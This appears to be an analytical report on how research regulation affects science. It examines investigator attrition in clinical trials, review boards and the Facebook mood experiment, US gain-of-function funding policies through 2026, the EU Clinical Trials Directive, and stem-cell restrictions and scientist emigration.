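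The database is also incomplete. Companies must keep a form for every investigator but do not have to send it to the FDA, so a person with one form on file may have led many trials. *The One-And-Done Investigator* (Ivsin, 2024) describes a survey of investigators with a single form by Harold Glass, who studies the trials industry. They reported a median of three mid- or late-stage trials in the previous three years. In *Examining the Stats*, Glass (2015) estimated the true share of one-time investigators at less than 20%. Only 27% of the people he contacted replied, and he acknowledged that those who had given up trial work might have been less likely to answer.

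Payment records give a more reliable count, because federal law makes drug companies report what they pay American doctors for research. In ACRP's *A Small Number of PIs Account for Most Activity in Pharma-Sponsored Trials* (2022), Glass and his business partner Andy Guy used these records to estimate that 20.3% of active investigators will only ever run one company-funded drug trial. The number of people leading such trials was fairly steady, at 28,292 in 2014 and 26,115 in 2020. Glass and Guy run a consultancy that helps companies choose trial sites, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. The 20.3% estimate could be too high, since an investigator who moved to publicly funded trials would look like someone who had quit.

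*One and done* (Corneli and colleagues, 2017) asked investigators why they had stopped running trials. The survey went to 2,933 working email addresses and produced a sample of 201 people (Fordyce, 2021, *One and Done Survey Findings*). Of these, 109 had run one trial and were no longer running any. Of those 109, 44.4% wanted another trial but had no opportunity, and 28.9% had decided the work was not for them. The remaining 27% or so gave other reasons or named specific obstacles.

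Corneli and colleagues also asked what investigators had found difficult:

| Difficulty | Share reporting it |
|---|---|
| Balancing the trial with other work | 63.8% |
| Time the trial required | 63.4% |
| Data and safety reporting | 56.5% |
| Finance | 46.0% |

Only data and safety reporting is clearly a regulatory burden, although regulation also accounts for some of the time burden. The survey had no separate category for ethics review. Respondents could name several difficulties, so the table does not show that 56.5% left because of reporting. The causes are also hard to separate. One investigator complained of unpaid time and "constant paperwork, site visits, protocol amendments, and need to reconsent", which combines money, workload and regulation.

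If 20.3% of investigators stop after one trial, and 44.4% of those stop because they have no opportunity, then about 11% of all investigators stop for some other reason. That 11% is a rough upper limit on the effect of regulation, which can explain only part of it. The two percentages come from different samples, and the survey's response rate was about 7%, so the true figure could be quite different.

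Support from an employer seems to matter a lot. Fordyce, Malone and colleagues report in *Improving and sustaining the site investigator community* (2019) that academics who stopped working as investigators were more likely to say they lacked trials, while doctors in community practice were more likely to have chosen to stop. Investigators who continued partly credited well-trained staff and institutional support. A small practice with a single trial has to pay the full cost of a research coordinator.

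### What a company can do without a board

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered what 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds. It hid some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, to test whether emotions spread online. Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts.

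The effect was tiny, but many people were angry that Facebook had tried to change users' moods without asking them. Kramer and his co-authors argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. The Common Rule normally requires much more, including an explanation of the study's purpose, procedures and risks.

No board had to approve Facebook's experiment. Cornell's board decided the study fell outside its programme because Facebook had run it for internal purposes and the Cornell researchers had seen only the results. Facebook had no federal grant for the work and was not testing a drug or medical device, so neither federal rule applied. The journal's editor published an expression of concern about the lack of consent, but acknowledged that a private company did not have to follow the Common Rule. If Hancock had run the same experiment with a federal grant, he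 would have needed a board's approval.

A review board might well have approved Facebook's experiment without requiring consent. Boards can waive consent when a study poses minimal risk, the waiver does not harm subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would be impracticable without it. Still, a board would have considered those conditions before the experiment, and could have asked Facebook to exclude children or tell users afterwards. Facebook announced its own internal review process later in 2014, but no law required it to keep one.

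Clinical trials can fall into the same gap. Deborah Zarin of NIH and her colleagues examined 23,936 trials active in the United States in September 2013 and estimated that 5% to 16% of them fell under neither federal rule, according to Newsday's *Some U.S. clinical trials may fall into federal regulation gap*. That would be roughly 1,200 to 3,800 trials, which could include privately funded tests of new operations or behavioural therapies. Zarin thought the estimate was probably too high, because many universities apply the federal rules to all their research. The estimate also leaves out experiments like Facebook's, because it covers only registered clinical trials.

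Academics can rarely use the gap, because most leading medical journals require a board's approval and universities often require it regardless of who funds the study. A company that does not need a grant, journal publication or the FDA's permission can run the study without that approval.

### The case for review

Congress first required review boards after a scandal in government research. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study of untreated syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some of whom had the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the men. The study continued until the Associated Press exposed it in 1972, and Congress passed the National Research Act two years later. A board with outside members and a duty to check consent would have had clear grounds to stop the study.

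The economists Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker estimated in 2018 that disclosure of the scandal also made older Black men more distrustful of doctors and less likely to see them, and shortened their life expectancy at age 45 by up to a year and a half. If that is right, abusive research can harm far more people than it enrols, and preventing even one such scandal could justify a lot of paperwork. But the estimate doesn't show how much abuse review boards prevent.

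Review does not always protect research subjects. Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, and investigators later found that he had not been fully told about the known risks. The lead researcher had a financial interest in a company that stood to benefit, and the bodies overseeing the trial consisted largely of the university's own staff. Critics of university boards cite the case as an argument for independent ones. It is also a reason to doubt that authorities can learn much from a trial's approval about what happens in the clinic.

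Neither federal regulator has measured how well boards protect participants. GAO found that the regulators inspect boards infrequently and check whether they follow procedure. The office that oversees research funded by the health department aims for three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections of all kinds a year between 2010 and 2021. Both agencies have since asked experts how to measure effectiveness but have not adopted a new method. In December 2025 the health department said staff cuts were slowing its work on inspections.

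Trials that neither federal rule covers might offer a partial test. A researcher could compare their injuries and complaints with those in similar trials that a board had to review. But many uncovered trials go through a board voluntarily, so the researcher would have to identify the ones that had no review.

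## What did dual-use research policy do to the choice of experiments?

Dual-use policy stopped some experiments by cutting off their funding. A pause in 2014 affected 21 federally funded projects, 10 of which later received exemptions, and a broader suspension in 2025 affected more than 40. There is much less evidence about experiments that scientists redesigned or never proposed. In a survey taken before any of these policies existed, 15% of the life scientists who answered had changed their work because they feared misuse, most often by talking about their work less.

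### What scientists changed before the rules

The National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) invited 10,000 life scientists from the AAAS membership to take the survey, and 1,570 completed it, according to the National Academies' *Results of the Survey*. Laboratories already needed approval to hold select agents, but no federal policy yet covered dual-use research as such. One question was whether respondents had changed how they conducted or managed research because someone might use their results for bioterrorism. Of the 1,744 who answered that question, 260 said they had.

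| Change | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Limited conversations about the research | 156 | 9% |
| Decided against working with particular people | 72 | 4% |
| Decided against a specific project or experiment | 69 | 4% |
| Decided against seeking funding for a project | 58 | 3% |
| Left an area of research altogether | 49 | 3% |
| Modified a conference presentation | 40 | 2% |
| Modified a manuscript | 38 | 2% |
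| Decided against presenting at a conference | 31 | 2% |
| Decided against submitting a manuscript | 24 | 1% |

Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the share who had dropped a project, not sought funding for one or left an area must be between 4% and 10%, depending on how much those three groups overlapped. Scientists who considered their own research dual-use were more likely to have changed something (38%) than those who did not (11%).

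Most of the committee behind the survey had expected fewer changes, as had people at a biosecurity forum in Budapest, where 43 of 59 guessed that fewer than 10 American life scientists had taken steps of this kind. Journal screening had revealed little of this, but most of the changes in the survey came before there was a manuscript to screen. The American Society for Microbiology's journals had screened more than 16,000 manuscripts for dual-use problems, and authors had modified only four as a result. Two more went unpublished because their authors would not give full methods.

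The low response rate makes the 15% figure unreliable. If only the 260 who reported changes had made any, the share among all 10,000 invited would be 2.6%. People who worried about bioterrorism probably had more reason to reply. A quarter of respondents said they had worked with select agents, although fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally have been doing so at the time. Some may have meant work from before 2002, or may not have known which agents were on the list. Among respondents with select agent experience, 24% had changed something, against 11% of the others. Reweighting the answers so that only 10% have that experience lowers the total from 15% to about 12%, but doesn't remove any bias from worried people being more likely to reply.

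The survey also tested whether scientists recognise their own dual-use work. A federal advisory board had named seven categories of experiment that might need special review, such as making a microbe easier to transmit or resistant to drugs. Of the 82 respondents whose current research fell into one of these categories, 30% did not consider it dual-use. Some of them may have been right, because the board never assumed that every such experiment was of concern. Still, the result suggests that scientists will be inconsistent if a rule relies on them to classify their own projects.

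### Bird flu and the first policies

In 2011 two groups with NIH funding announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it. Most had caught it from birds, and it did not spread easily from person to person. Critics feared that a laboratory accident could release a strain that spread easily between people, or that someone could use the published method to make one.

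Yandell reports in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that researchers on the virus voluntarily stopped work in early 2012 and resumed in January 2013. This shows that a small field can agree to stop for a year when its members expect that the government would otherwise impose something worse, though the halt delayed the experiments rather than replacing them with different ones.

The Dutch government instead treated Fouchier's manuscript as a sensitive technology that he could not send to an American journal without an export licence. He applied under protest in April 2012 and got the licence. A Dutch court later upheld the requirement, but in 2015 an appeal court annulled that ruling without settling whether such papers need a licence. Because the requirement came after the experiment, it could affect Fouchier's choice of research only by making him expect the same trouble next time.

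The American policy of March 2012 required federal agencies to identify dual-use research of concern among the projects they funded. It covered only experiments that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and fell into one of seven categories, which were much like those in the survey. A second policy in 2014 made scientists and their institutions responsible for identifying such work. A researcher could therefore avoid both policies by using an unlisted microbe or by changing the experiment so that it fell outside the seven categories.

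### The 2014 pause

In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories, the U.S. Government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists who already had funding for such work to stop voluntarily.

Kawaoka complied, saying he would start no new projects and would consult officials about experiments already under way, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014). A few days later he told NPR he was pausing H5N1 transmission studies the government had already approved, and warned that continued pauses would slow work on vaccines and antivirals.

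According to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025), NIH's infectious disease institute first sent 18 letters to 14 institutions. The institute used the letters to ask investigators to work out whether the pause applied to them, and ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, warned in a fact sheet that the number could change. NIH's director, Francis Collins, later put the total at 21 projects, according to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*. Ten of them, on influenza or MERS, received exceptions, and the other 11 did not.

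The pause lasted three years, until December 2017. Discover's *NIH to Resume Funding Controversial 'Gain-of-Function' Research* reported that scientists who still wanted to do the work then had to resubmit their proposals, and that some of the research was out of date by then. A three-year suspension can therefore end a project even if the authority never refuses it.

The figure of 21 leaves out experiments that scientists decided not to propose. NIH kept accepting applications for the affected work during the pause, according to its *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, so a count of applications before and after October 2014 might show how many scientists the pause deterred. The same notice let laboratories go on testing naturally occurring viruses, an obvious substitute, unless they expected the tests to make a virus more dangerous.

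In January 2017 the White House told agencies how to review experiments expected to create, transfer or use enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic. The health department adopted a review process that December, which allowed the pause to end. The department would review proposals for such work, including paused projects that Wolinetz of NIH discussed in a presentation, before they were funded. No other agency set up its own process.

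The definition of an enhanced pathogen was open to dispute. In one NIH-funded study, researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology put spike proteins from eight coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus called WIV1. Viruses use these proteins to attach to host cells. The altered virus could infect human cells, and critics argue the pause should have covered the work. Others reply that the original virus could infect human cells too, so the experiment had not enhanced it. NIH reportedly concluded that neither the pause nor the 2017 process applied.

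### Would safer experiments do?

One argument for stricter rules is that an accident in most laboratories hurts the people working there, but an engineered flu virus could infect people worldwide who never agreed to the experiment and gain nothing from it. Some ethicists therefore argue that the work is acceptable only if no safer method could produce the same public health benefit. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) review this debate in *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* and cite a 2014 argument by the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Alison Galvani that safer strategies, such as less hazardous stand-ins, could achieve many of the claimed benefits. Another critic, Evans, argues that no precaution can fully account for human error in a high-containment laboratory.

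Many virologists reply that the stand-ins often lack the traits they need to study. A harmless relative may differ in how well it infects cells, how long it survives and how the body responds to it, so it can't show whether a dangerous virus is close to spreading between people. Supporters of the experiments say that knowing which mutations matter helps officials choose strains for vaccine stockpiles. Some gain-of-function research is also less alarming than it sounds, because its purpose is treatment. For example, the natural MERS virus does not infect small laboratory animals in a way that makes them useful for study, so researchers adapt the virus to the animals before testing drugs.

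How much a restriction holds back research depends on whether safer experiments can replace the restricted ones. If Lipsitch and Galvani are right, researchers who switch to safer experiments will still learn most of what matters, and the public will be safer. If the virologists are right, those researchers will keep publishing but leave the important questions unanswered, and the loss won't show up in publication counts.

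Researchers also disagree about how likely an accident is. Institutions report laboratory incidents to different agencies or to no outside body, and no single body collects the reports. Some researchers doubt that a risk–benefit assessment can settle the question without better data. Others point out that people in many fields make such assessments with incomplete evidence, and that a lack of recorded accidents is a poor reason to skip one. The second view is more convincing, because a funder that declines to assess the risk still has to decide whether to pay for the experiment.

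### The 2024 policy and the workshop in Reno

The policy announced in May 2024 combined the rules on dual-use research with those on enhanced pathogens. According to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), it would have required special review for more studies, though the increase was smaller than under a 2023 proposal that many scientists had opposed. Institutions had a year to prepare.

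In October 2024, Gillum and colleagues held a two-day workshop in Reno, Nevada, with 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers from universities, medical institutes and federal laboratories. They randomly assigned participants to small groups, recorded the discussions and coded more than 200,000 words of transcript by theme. Participants mostly supported the policy's aims but found it wordy, repetitive and unclear about what it covered. One group said that some people responsible for applying the policy "literally don't know how to apply this". One participant worried that institutions would reach different decisions under the same rules.

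A vague rule can affect the choice of experiments more widely than a strict, clear one. If a biosafety officer can't tell an investigator whether a study needs review, the investigator may drop or redesign it even though a regulator would have allowed it. A bolder colleague can decide that the same vague rule doesn't apply.

Participants also feared that research would migrate to less regulated places, at home as well as abroad, because the policy covered only federally funded work. There is ample capacity for this inside the United States, where the private sector does about a quarter of the research on human pathogens, by one 2023 estimate. But Gillum and colleagues recorded no case of migration, and the policy never took effect, so nobody could observe how scientists responded to it. They also recruited participants by invitation, through professional networks and biosafety associations,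 which reach people who administer such policies and so have good reason to notice the paperwork.

### The suspensions of 2025

The presidential order of 5 May 2025 that halted the 2024 policy also required agencies to suspend "dangerous" gain-of-function research on any infectious agent or toxin. Two days later NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, and on 18 June it gave grantees until the end of the month to search their projects, including unfunded collaborations, for it. NIH would consider no exceptions (NIH 2025).

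| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any infectious agent or toxin |
| Existing projects affected | 21 | More than 40 by July 2025 |
| Exceptions | Possible, and 10 projects got one | None |
| New applications | Accepted | Refused |

The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for tuberculosis research, counted at least 22 awards for research on the disease among those suspended. NIH's deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. Twelve of the 22 tuberculosis awards fell under the part of the definition about making a microbe resistant to treatment. According to the group, most of the 22 studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system, and some aimed to weaken the bacterium.

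The group opposes the suspensions, but NIH agrees that managers overruled the agency's specialists. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH said that staff at its infectious disease institute had identified projects that might meet the definition, then "inappropriately" judged which ones did and shortened the list. Memoli ordered them to submit all the projects for a temporary pause. The number of suspended awards is not a count of dangerous experiments, because it includes some that NIH's reviewers had considered safe.

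Tuberculosis scientists had little reason to expect the suspensions. The 2014 pause did not cover bacteria, and the suspended awards had already passed peer review and complied with the existing safety rules. Other scientists may have learned from the change that a familiar method and a microbe outside the controversy don't protect a grant. In July 2025, ASM (the American Society for Microbiology) led a letter objecting to the suspension of dozens of grants, including research "long recognized as essential to public health".

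There is little evidence of self-censorship since then. Nobody appears to have repeated the AAAS survey, and scientists who quietly drop an experiment from a proposal leave no record of it. In one case the funder itself limited the research. NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases in 2026 but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, a restriction researchers called at odds with the programme's mission, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

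### The policy of July 2026

The funding ban that the United States Government issued in July 2026 has no list of agents. It covers any microbe or biological toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or even materials. Seven outcomes can bring a project under the ban, if the result could seriously harm society:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules
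- disrupting immunity to it or the effect of a vaccine
- making it resist drugs or other treatments, or evade detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- creating or reconstituting an eradicated or extinct agent

These categories are nearly the same as the seven in the AAAS survey. Scientists can no longer avoid review by switching to an unlisted microbe. To avoid it, they now have to change what the experiment does or argue that the consequences could not be serious.

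The lead investigator first classifies the project and signs a statement of the result. Work counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect one of the outcomes with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are possible but highly unlikely. Before the independent review body considers such a project, the investigator and an institutional committee of at least five life scientists must write a plan for reducing its risks. The project can be approved only if the plan includes changes to the experiment that ensure it never becomes dangerous gain-of-function research. An official at the institution certifies every application, the agency checks the investigator's classification, and the review body may audit up to 25% of the negative classifications each year.

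The policy bans federal money for any life-science research in a "country of concern", and for research in other foreign countries by institutions or individuals on a government list. An agency may fund other foreign work that could threaten health or security only after assessing the risk and the institution's ability to oversee the work. Purely computational research remains legal unless it involves a listed country, institution or person, so a scientist could design a virus on a computer but could not use a federal grant to build it if it met the definition. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor biological research that uses AI.

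The penalties include the loss of current grants and a funding ban of up to five years, and researchers can face them for an honest mistake, such as failing to recognise that a project has turned dangerous. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the institution's own, which gives universities a reason to discourage borderline proposals before any agency sees them.

Suppose a laboratory must decide whether to declare a borderline experiment. Suppose also that the review body audits the full 25% of negative answers, disagrees with one in ten of the borderline ones it checks, and imposes a five-year funding ban for every disagreement. Answering "no" then carries a 2.5% chance of losing 60 months of funding, an expected loss of 1.5 months. Answering "yes" delays the project by about three months if the review body meets its 90-day target. If the project accounts for half of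 the laboratory's funding, that delay is also equivalent to losing about 1.5 months of funding. The expected losses are equal, but few laboratories could survive five years without federal money, so most scientists would probably not risk answering "no". They can avoid both losses by changing the experiment until it is clearly outside the definition. This is therefore the most likely response wherever the changed experiment would still produce a publishable result.

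In its summary, the United States Government maintains that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with a single, clear standard and does not prohibit the development of vaccines and other essential medical products. ASM disagrees. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in facilities and training to do the research safely rather than risk prohibiting work that detects, prevents and treats illness.

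Lipsitch's view is more telling because he has long wanted tighter control of these experiments and cautiously welcomed the 2025 order. He said that the ways agencies could apply the new policy "range from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Either is possible because so much depends on what reviewers count as a serious consequence for society. The policy gives agencies deadlines of 17 November 2026 and 16 January 2027 for guidance on how to apply it.

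## Do researchers move abroad to avoid regulation?

Regulation has pushed some research abroad, but few scientists seem to have emigrated because of it. After the United States restricted funding for stem-cell research in 2001, work by US-only teams fell sharply, while joint papers with foreign scientists soon recovered. Drug companies run a smaller share of their trials in Europe than they used to, partly because approval there is slow but mostly because trials have multiplied elsewhere. The evidence that scientists emigrate to escape rules consists largely of job offers, stated intentions and moves by a few well-known scientists.

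Relocation can mean that a scientist emigrates, that a project goes to a partner in another country, or that a company chooses a different country for its next study. Emigrating is the hardest, because the scientist has to find a job, get a visa and move a family and perhaps a laboratory. Sending a project to a partner may require little more than an agreement about who does which experiments. A company that already runs trials in ten countries can leave one out of the next trial without moving anybody. A modest regulatory burden might therefore change where companies run trials long before it leads anyone to emigrate.

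Trial registers list the countries where companies run trials, but not why they chose them. The addresses on scientific papers show who worked with whom, but not where each experiment took place. Most of the evidence on emigration comes from surveys, and many people who say in a survey that they might leave never do.

### European trials after 2004

The European Union adopted its Clinical Trials Directive in 2001, and member states had to apply it from May 2004. It required sponsors, the companies or universities responsible for trials, to get an ethical review and a national authority's permission before enrolling anyone. They also had to report changes to a trial and its final results (Hartmann and Hartmann-Vareilles, 2006, *The Clinical Trials Directive*).

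The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)369* (2012) reports that companies needed about twice as many staff to handle authorisation after the Clinical Trials Directive. Their insurance fees rose by 800%, although the Commission had no evidence that injuries to participants had become more common or more expensive. Administrative costs for universities and other non-commercial sponsors rose by 98%. The average delay before a trial started grew by 90% to 152 days, which implies an earlier average of about 80. The Commission credited the Directive with making trials safer and their data more reliable, but proposed to replace it.

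Applications to run clinical trials in the EU fell by 25% between 2007 and 2011. CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal, reported in 2012 that many companies and researchers attributed the fall to sponsors leaving for countries with more favourable rules. The European Commission warned against blaming the Clinical Trials Directive alone, and Prescrire (2013), a French drug bulletin, argued that the worldwide context also mattered.

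The size of the fall also depends on the starting year. *Impact assessment of the European Clinical Trials Directive* (Hartmann, 2012) reports that applications rose from 3,969 in 2005 to 5,028 in 2007, when the Directive was already in force. The 2011 total of about 3,800 was only 4% below that of 2005. Some delay in the Directive's effects would be expected, since France and the Netherlands applied it two years late and companies plan trials well ahead. But no comparable EU-wide count exists from before May 2004, so these totals cannot show the Directive's first effects.

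Hartmann got around this by collecting national figures from 2001 to 2009 for the six countries that authorised the most trials. He fitted a straight line to each country's applications to estimate the average yearly change.

| Country | All trials | Commercial sponsors | Non-commercial sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | +5.0% | +1.3% | +13.0% |
| Spain | +2.5% | +3.1% | +0.7% |
| Netherlands | −1.9% | −2.0% | −1.9% |
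| Germany | −2.3% | no data | no data |
| France | −3.0% | −2.8% | −3.4% |
| United Kingdom | −5.3% | −0.4% | −15.2% |

Italy and Spain gained trials, which suggests that the Directive did not simply drive trials out of Europe, since that should have caused a decline in all six countries. Hartmann thinks faster and more transparent approval helped Italy and Spain, while Britain and Germany had more to lose because their previous systems were lighter.

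Britain's decline was almost entirely in academic trials. Applications from universities and other non-commercial sponsors fell by 57%, from an average of 592 a year in the three years before the change to 256 a year in the three years after it. Commercial applications fell by 12%. A hospital doctor who wants to test a treatment on her own patients can't easily do it in another country, so most of the lost academic trials probably never took place, rather than moving abroad. The Directive was not the only cause, because Britain had also reorganised its ethics committees and added local approvals within the National Health Service.

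Money can do a lot to offset a burden of this kind, as Italy's experience shows. The country waived academic sponsors' fees and taxed drug companies' promotional budgets at 5% to pay for independent research. Non-commercial applications rose from 153 to 260 a year. Then in 2009 a decree set minimum insurance requirements, many institutions limited the trials their staff could start, and academic applications fell for the first time in eight years.

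### Europe's shrinking share

Relocation explains less of the longer decline in Europe's share of the world's trials than it appears to. *Assessing the clinical trial ecosystem in Europe* (Nedog, 2024) reports that the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) had 22% of new commercial trials in 2013 and 12% in 2023. It presented these figures for EFPIA, a trade association of drug companies that would benefit from lighter rules.

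For most of that decade, the number of European trials did not fall. Companies started 1,287 in 2013 and 1,396 in 2022, but the world total grew much faster. If companies had started as many European trials in 2023 as in 2013, Europe's share would still have dropped to about 16%. Growth elsewhere therefore accounts for roughly two-thirds of the lost share.

Much of that growth was in China, where commercial trial starts rose from 727 in 2018 to 1,412 in 2023. Nedog attributes China's rise to wider public reimbursement of medicines, a large pool of untreated patients, and more Chinese companies sponsoring trials. Most of the additional Chinese trials ran only in China. A Chinese company testing a drug on Chinese patients has not moved a trial out of Europe. Europe's loss of share is much smaller among trials that run in several countries.

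Trends in commercial trial starts have differed widely between countries under the same EU rules. Between 2018 and 2023, starts fell by a third in Germany, from 618 to 417, but barely changed in Spain, from 491 to 485. Spain set up trials faster than any other large EU country. This suggests that how a country applies the rules, and how quickly its hospitals sign contracts, may matter more than the text of the law.

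The strongest sign of a regulatory effect is the drop in 2023. Trial starts in Europe fell by 29% that year, to 997, while the world total fell by 14%. A new EU regulation had replaced the Directive on 31 January 2022, and after a one-year transition sponsors had to use it for all new applications, as *Clinical Trial Authorisation* explains. Thacker, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *The EU’s Biotech Act (Part 2)*, say the regulation struggled to improve matters because it was unexpectedly complex to implement. Some of the missing trials may only have been delayed until the next year. But Europe has not fully recovered. According to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), Western Europe was still the region that companies used most in 2025, but they used it 17% less than in 2019.

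The EU is trying to win trials back by speeding up approval. Its proposed Biotech Act would cut the time allowed for authorising a multinational trial from 106 days to 75, and the Commission hopes for 500 more such trials over five years. Thacker and colleagues, who work for IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug firms, expect the Act to help. They also list factors it may not change, including hospitals' capacity, ease of recruiting patients and the prospect of selling the drug locally.

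### American trials in foreign clinics

American companies were running many of their trials abroad by the late 2000s. A team led by Seth Glickman of Duke University used a public register to examine large, late-stage trials in 2007. Of 509 industry-sponsored trials, 157 took place entirely outside the United States, and 13,521 of the 24,206 study sites (56%) were abroad, according to Duke Health. The number of FDA-registered investigators based abroad had grown by 15% a year since 2002, while the number in the United States had fallen slightly.

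The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Challenges to FDA's Ability to Monitor and Inspect Foreign Clinical Trials* (2010) examined the trials behind products approved in 2008. In those trials, 78% of participants took part abroad, and the FDA was 16 times more likely to inspect an investigator in the US than one overseas (Psychiatric News, *Investigation Finds Little Oversight of Foreign Clinical Trial Sites*). The agency had inspected only 0.7% of foreign sites (Strickler, *Report Raises Concern Over Foreign Drug Trials*).

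A company that moves a trial abroad still needs the FDA to accept its data. But it can avoid slow negotiations with American hospitals and their review boards, and most of the risk of an inspection. Neither set of figures shows how much companies valued this compared with lower costs and easier recruitment.

Hartmann's worldwide comparison is some evidence against the idea that sponsors move trials abroad to avoid regulation. Trial applications were also growing in the United States, by about 7% a year, so foreign sites mostly added to American research rather than replacing it. Applications grew fastest, by 30% a year or more, in South Korea and China, which had recently adopted international standards for running trials. Sponsors went there as supervision became stricter, presumably because data that met those standards was worth more to them.

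Cost and regulation are hard to separate, because a rule that requires more staff or insurance also raises costs. The Commission said its own Directive had worsened existing problems such as high salaries. Slow approval probably drives researchers away from a country that is already expensive, but not from one with cheap labour and plenty of patients.

### Stem-cell projects and foreign partners

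The best evidence on individual projects comes from research on human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of tissue and are normally obtained by destroying an embryo. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines. Private money could still pay for work on new lines, but a laboratory doing both kinds of work had to keep them physically separate. The administration had promised more than 60 eligible lines. Five years later there were 21, all grown on mouse cells, which made them harder to use in medicine.

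Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated what this did to American research. They took 16 important early papers on human embryonic stem cells and counted the later papers that cited them, separating American authors from foreign ones. For comparison they did the same with 51 early papers on RNA interference, a method of silencing genes. That field also began with an American breakthrough in 1998 and was about as fashionable, but the policy did not touch it. In simplified form, they calculated:

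Relative American output = (US ÷ foreign change in stem-cell papers) ÷ (US ÷ foreign change in RNA interference papers)

American follow-on research was about 59% below the expected level in 2002–03 and about 29% below it in 2004–07 (estimates of 0.41 and 0.71, where 1 means the policy had no effect). By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

Some of the fall came before the policy could have caused it. American output was already 51% below the expected level in 2001, although a paper typically takes six months to a year to appear. Furman and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty, since the new administration had frozen review of stem-cell grant applications while it decided on its policy. The estimate also compares American researchers with foreign ones, so if research abroad expanded in response to the American restrictions, the American decline would look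 larger than it was.

Furman and colleagues also used research on adult and animal stem cells as the comparison, and the American shortfall then appeared only in 2002 and 2003. They prefer the RNA interference comparison because a scientist who lost funding for human embryonic cells could easily switch to mouse cells, which would distort the stem cell comparison.

The recovery was uneven. Researchers at the 25 leading American universities had almost caught up after 2003, but those elsewhere in the country had not fully done so by 2007. Rich universities could raise private money. For example, the stem-cell institute Harvard founded had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. Joint papers by American and foreign authors fell in 2001, with no effect evident after that, whereas papers with only American authors fell much further.

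Working with a foreign partner was therefore probably one way around the restriction. A British or Israeli laboratory could use its own government's money to work with new cell lines while the American partner did the parts that federal rules allowed. The papers don't prove that any particular experiment moved, since some of these collaborations would have existed anyway. Whether a foreign partner helps also depends on what the rule controls. Foreign co-authorship on anthrax papers declined after the select agent laws, and the 2026 dual-use policy limits federal money for some experiments abroad.

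### Scientists who emigrate

Fears of an American brain drain began when Roger Pedersen, a stem-cell scientist, left the University of California at San Francisco for Britain in 2001. His departure became a symbol of President Bush's stem-cell policy, but he had decided to leave before Bush announced it. He blamed the political uncertainty that threatened his research, according to *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006).

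Levine tried to find out how many others might follow. In autumn 2005 he surveyed 1,033 American stem-cell scientists and got 365 usable replies. A few months later he surveyed biomedical researchers in less controversial fields and got 1,029 usable replies. Among heads of laboratories, 34% of the stem-cell scientists thought they would probably leave their institution within three to four years, compared with 21% of the others. Stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws rated their chance of leaving 1.1 points higher on a ten-point scale, after allowing for anything that made biomedical scientists in general want to leave those states.

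Researchers who leave an institution may stay in the country. Junior stem-cell scientists were more likely than other junior researchers to name a foreign country as their preferred destination (21% against 7%), but many of them had grown up and trained abroad. When Levine asked laboratory heads for the most important factor in a move, 37% chose the strength of the network of collaborators and 15% chose state funding for stem-cell research.

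Levine also asked about job offers and published the results in *Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (2006). Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 5.3 times as likely as other laboratory heads to have had an offer from abroad in the previous year, according to excerpts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). California, where voters had approved $3 billion for the field in 2004, accounted for about 34% of the offers to stem-cell scientists and 11% of the offers to other researchers. Foreign universities would have been keen to recruit from such a fashionable field whatever the American policy, so the offers are weak evidence that the restrictions made researchers leave.

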